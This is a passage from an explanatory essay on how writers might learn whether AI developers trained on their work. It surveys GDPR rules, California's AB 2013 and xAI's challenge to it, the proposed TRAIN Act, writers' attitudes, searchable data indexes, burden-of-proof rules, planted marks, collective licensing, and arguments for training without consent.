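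Membership tests do little better than guessing on ordinary posts, so a company could cite their failure as evidence that its model is anonymous. Privacy regulators could respond by pointing to the authorship experiments. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote more than half of the ICML reviews that Desai and colleagues showed it, so it must have learned a good deal about those people. Whatever regulators decide about the model, the stored training files remain personal data if they contain Ilse's signed posts.

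The opinion also covers consent, which companies don't always need because the GDPR allows them to rely on a "legitimate interest" instead. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a company must identify that interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. People can object to this use of their data, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If a company trained on personal data unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data or, in serious cases, the model. But if the model is anonymous, the earlier breach doesn't make using it unlawful.

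Even a successful objection covers only the data the company links to the person who objects. Meta lets Europeans object to training on their public posts, but warns that it may still process information about them that appears in other people's posts.

### California's law and the TRAIN Act

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data behind any generative AI system they have offered to Californians since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the company collected them. The law doesn't require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's disclosure groups its sources into broad categories, such as public material and information from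 users, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. Ilse, whose blog is public, can't tell from these categories whether OpenAI trained on it.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the state is violating the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law, faulting the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so companies still have to comply.

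Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's appeals court brief supporting the law. In the brief, the institute argues that courts should be more lenient with laws that make companies publish accurate facts about their products. At the hearing, a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. That is a fair question because the law covers twelve open-ended topics, but the summaries so far have been too general to reveal much to a rival.

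The TRAIN Act, a bill before the US Congress, would do much more for an individual. Senator Peter Welch's office's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025) starts from the problem Ilse has, that copyright owners have "no reliable way" to confirm that a company trained on their work. The procedure would go like this:

1. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a company trained on their work asks a federal district court for a subpoena. Mondaq explains that the court's clerk would issue it.
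2. The company must hand over copies of the training material, or records that are "sufficient to identify with certainty" the works it used, in the words of Senator Peter Welch's office's *TRAIN Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025).
3. If the company doesn't comply, courts will presume that it copied the work, and the company will have to prove otherwise.

Much would depend on how courts read "good faith". If a hunch is enough, companies will get many requests from people who think a chatbot sounds like them. If courts expect real evidence, writers will already need some of the information the subpoena is meant to reveal. As a middle course, courts could accept evidence that the company had access to the text, such as a crawler's visit in the server logs or a match in a public collection.

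Only copyright owners would have this right. It would cover Ilse's posts but not the newspaper's profile of her, which she could ask about under the GDPR.

Welch and three other senators, two of them Republicans, introduced the Senate version, US Congress' *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act*, in July 2025. House sponsors introduced their version on 22 January 2026, and it went to committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *US HR7209* (2026). Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to start again unless both chambers pass the bill by early January 2027.

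### What writers say they want

Gero, Desai and colleagues interviewed 33 North American novelists, poets, memoirists and fan fiction writers for about an hour each for *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers chose people who differed in how they published, how much they earned from writing and whether they used AI. They asked the writers what they thought about their work being used as training data and under what conditions, if any, they would agree to it.

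The writers based their reasoning on three ideas. They saw themselves as part of a chain in which writers learn from one another, and wondered where a language model fits. They wanted respect for writing as skilled, slow work. They thought that a machine lacks the body and emotions that go into human writing. Gero and colleagues conclude that the writers were more concerned about imbalances of power than about the technology.

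Several of their worries bear on opt-outs. The writers felt they had little control over what companies do with their work, and they found it hard to decide how much their own contribution mattered when it was such a small part of the whole. Some cared so much about who was collecting the text that the researchers added a question distinguishing companies from nonprofits and research groups. The usual controls are too crude to reflect these preferences. A robots.txt file can refuse one crawler and admit another, but it can't admit a crawler for research and refuse the same crawler for a commercial product.

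Larger surveys show strong feelings but give less detail. At the end of 2023, the Authors Guild surveyed 2,400 of its members and reported "nearly universal opposition" to training on authors' works without permission. The Guild was suing OpenAI at the time, and members who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply. Some of the same authors might also agree to a licence, since the result concerns training without permission. In a survey of more than 400 visual artists, most wanted companies to disclose their training data. Neither survey covers bloggers or forum posters, who far outnumber novelists among people who write on the web.

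### Making companies search their own data

The most direct remedy would be a law requiring each developer to keep its training text in searchable form and to tell writers who ask whether their work is in it. Searching would need little hardware. An infini-gram index of 10 trillion tokens would take about three bytes for each token and six for its place in the sorted list, or roughly 90 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks.

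The rest of the work would take more effort. Developers train many models on different mixtures of data and would have to record which mixture went into which model. They would also have to keep old files, although privacy law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary and Anthropic's settlement with authors requires it to destroy its pirated books. A company could instead keep short codes calculated from each run of, say, 50 words, and discard the text. Ilse could then submit a passage and the company could check whether its codes were on file, though the check would miss a copy with a word changed every few lines.

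Companies would object that the answers reveal trade secrets. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Answering yes or no to one site's owner reveals very little, but thousands of owners could pool their answers and reconstruct much of the list. xAI's opponents question whether the material deserves this protection. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the advocacy group CAIDP complains that xAI is claiming personal and copyrighted material it took from others as its own secret.

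Privacy is a harder problem, because an index that anyone could search would help stalkers and fraudsters. If a training file contains the words "call Ilse on" followed by a nine-digit phone number, a stranger could search for the phrase with each possible first digit, keep the one that gives a match, and move on to the next. That would take at most 90 searches, compared with up to a billion guesses at the full number. Companies would need to limit the number of searches, accept only long passages and check who is searching. A blogger can prove that she owns her site by publishing a code on it, but proving who wrote an anonymous comment is much harder.

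### Changing who has to prove it

Another proposal would let companies decide what records to keep, but make them bear the risk of not having any. Once a writer had shown some initial evidence, the court would presume that the company used the text unless the company proved otherwise. The TRAIN Act would create such a presumption only when a company ignores a subpoena.

A membership test on a single post would be poor initial evidence for a writer's claim. If only one post in ten was in the training data, a test that flags 5% of the posts that were in it and 1% of those that weren't would support nine mistaken claims for every five valid ones. It would also miss 95% of the valid claims. Evidence that the company could have collected the text would be better, because a company with good records can check the claim and rebut it if it is mistaken.

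Developers would say that this rule requires them to prove a negative, which is a serious complaint from a small developer. A university team that trains on Common Crawl could face claims from anyone with an archived page. But the team can usually publish its data or name the exact version it used, as the developers of OLMo and Apertus do, so that people can check for themselves. The rule would most affect companies that train on undisclosed data and keep poor records, and it would affect an honest company that had lost its records as much as a dishonest one.

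### Legal backing for planted marks

A company could also keep its data secret and let an independent arbiter test its models for marks that writers planted in advance. If a writer adds a new mark on the day she refuses training, a positive result would show that the company trained on text copied after her refusal.

Lawmakers would have to decide whether companies may filter repeated strings out of training data. Such filters improve a model, and a developer can use them without any wish to hide evidence, but they would also remove many of the marks that writers add to their text to detect training. Banning the filters would preserve those marks but leave spammers' junk in the data. A positive test result also wouldn't show whether the company itself ignored a writer's opt-out or trained on somebody else's copy.

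### Paying writers as a group

Collective licensing avoids the question of whether a particular post was in the training data. A collecting society would license many writers' work together, much as GEMA does for music, and share the fees among them. It would need only a rough estimate of how much each writer contributed.

The Authors Alliance, a group of authors who write for the public benefit, considers licensing schemes for training data impractical and bad policy. The arithmetic for a blogger supports the first point. If companies paid $1 billion a year for 10 trillion tokens and the society divided it by length, each token would earn a hundredth of a cent. Ilse's blog would earn about $39 a year and a long novel perhaps $13, compared with about $3,100 per book, before fees, in the *Bartz* settlement. Paying Ilse could cost more than she receives. A society could give more weight to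 books or spend the money on grants, but then it would no longer be paying each writer for their own work. Payment also doesn't help a writer who doesn't want a model trained on her work at any price.

### Training without individual consent

Some people think companies shouldn't need permission to train on published writing. The Authors Alliance argues that most such training is fair use under American law, the defence that succeeded for training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. *Authors wary of content ownership despite court ruling on Anthropic case* (Veltman, 2026) reports that companies may still train on books they buy legally. *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged* (Pinsent Masons) reports that 49 technologists, academics and executives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, warned in an open letter that developers would not build new AI systems in Europe unless regulators made European data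 easier to use.

The case for training models on people's writing without permission is stronger than many writers think. Any one person's text makes almost no difference to a large model, and asking hundreds of millions of people for permission would be impossible. Requiring licences would favour the richest companies, which can afford them. Widespread refusal could leave models with less information about the subjects and languages of the people who refuse.

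A model trained on everyone's text depends on their combined contributions, even though it could do without any one of them. The people who supplied the text may also lose work to it, a concern Gero and colleagues heard. Public benefit is a good argument for allowing training if the public shares in the gains, but so far much of the money has gone to a few companies.

Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies only the training. It doesn't justify keeping Ilse from finding out whether companies used her posts. Companies withhold that information because of trade secrecy, cost and fear of lawsuits, and they would have much less reason to fear lawsuits if the law already allowed the training.
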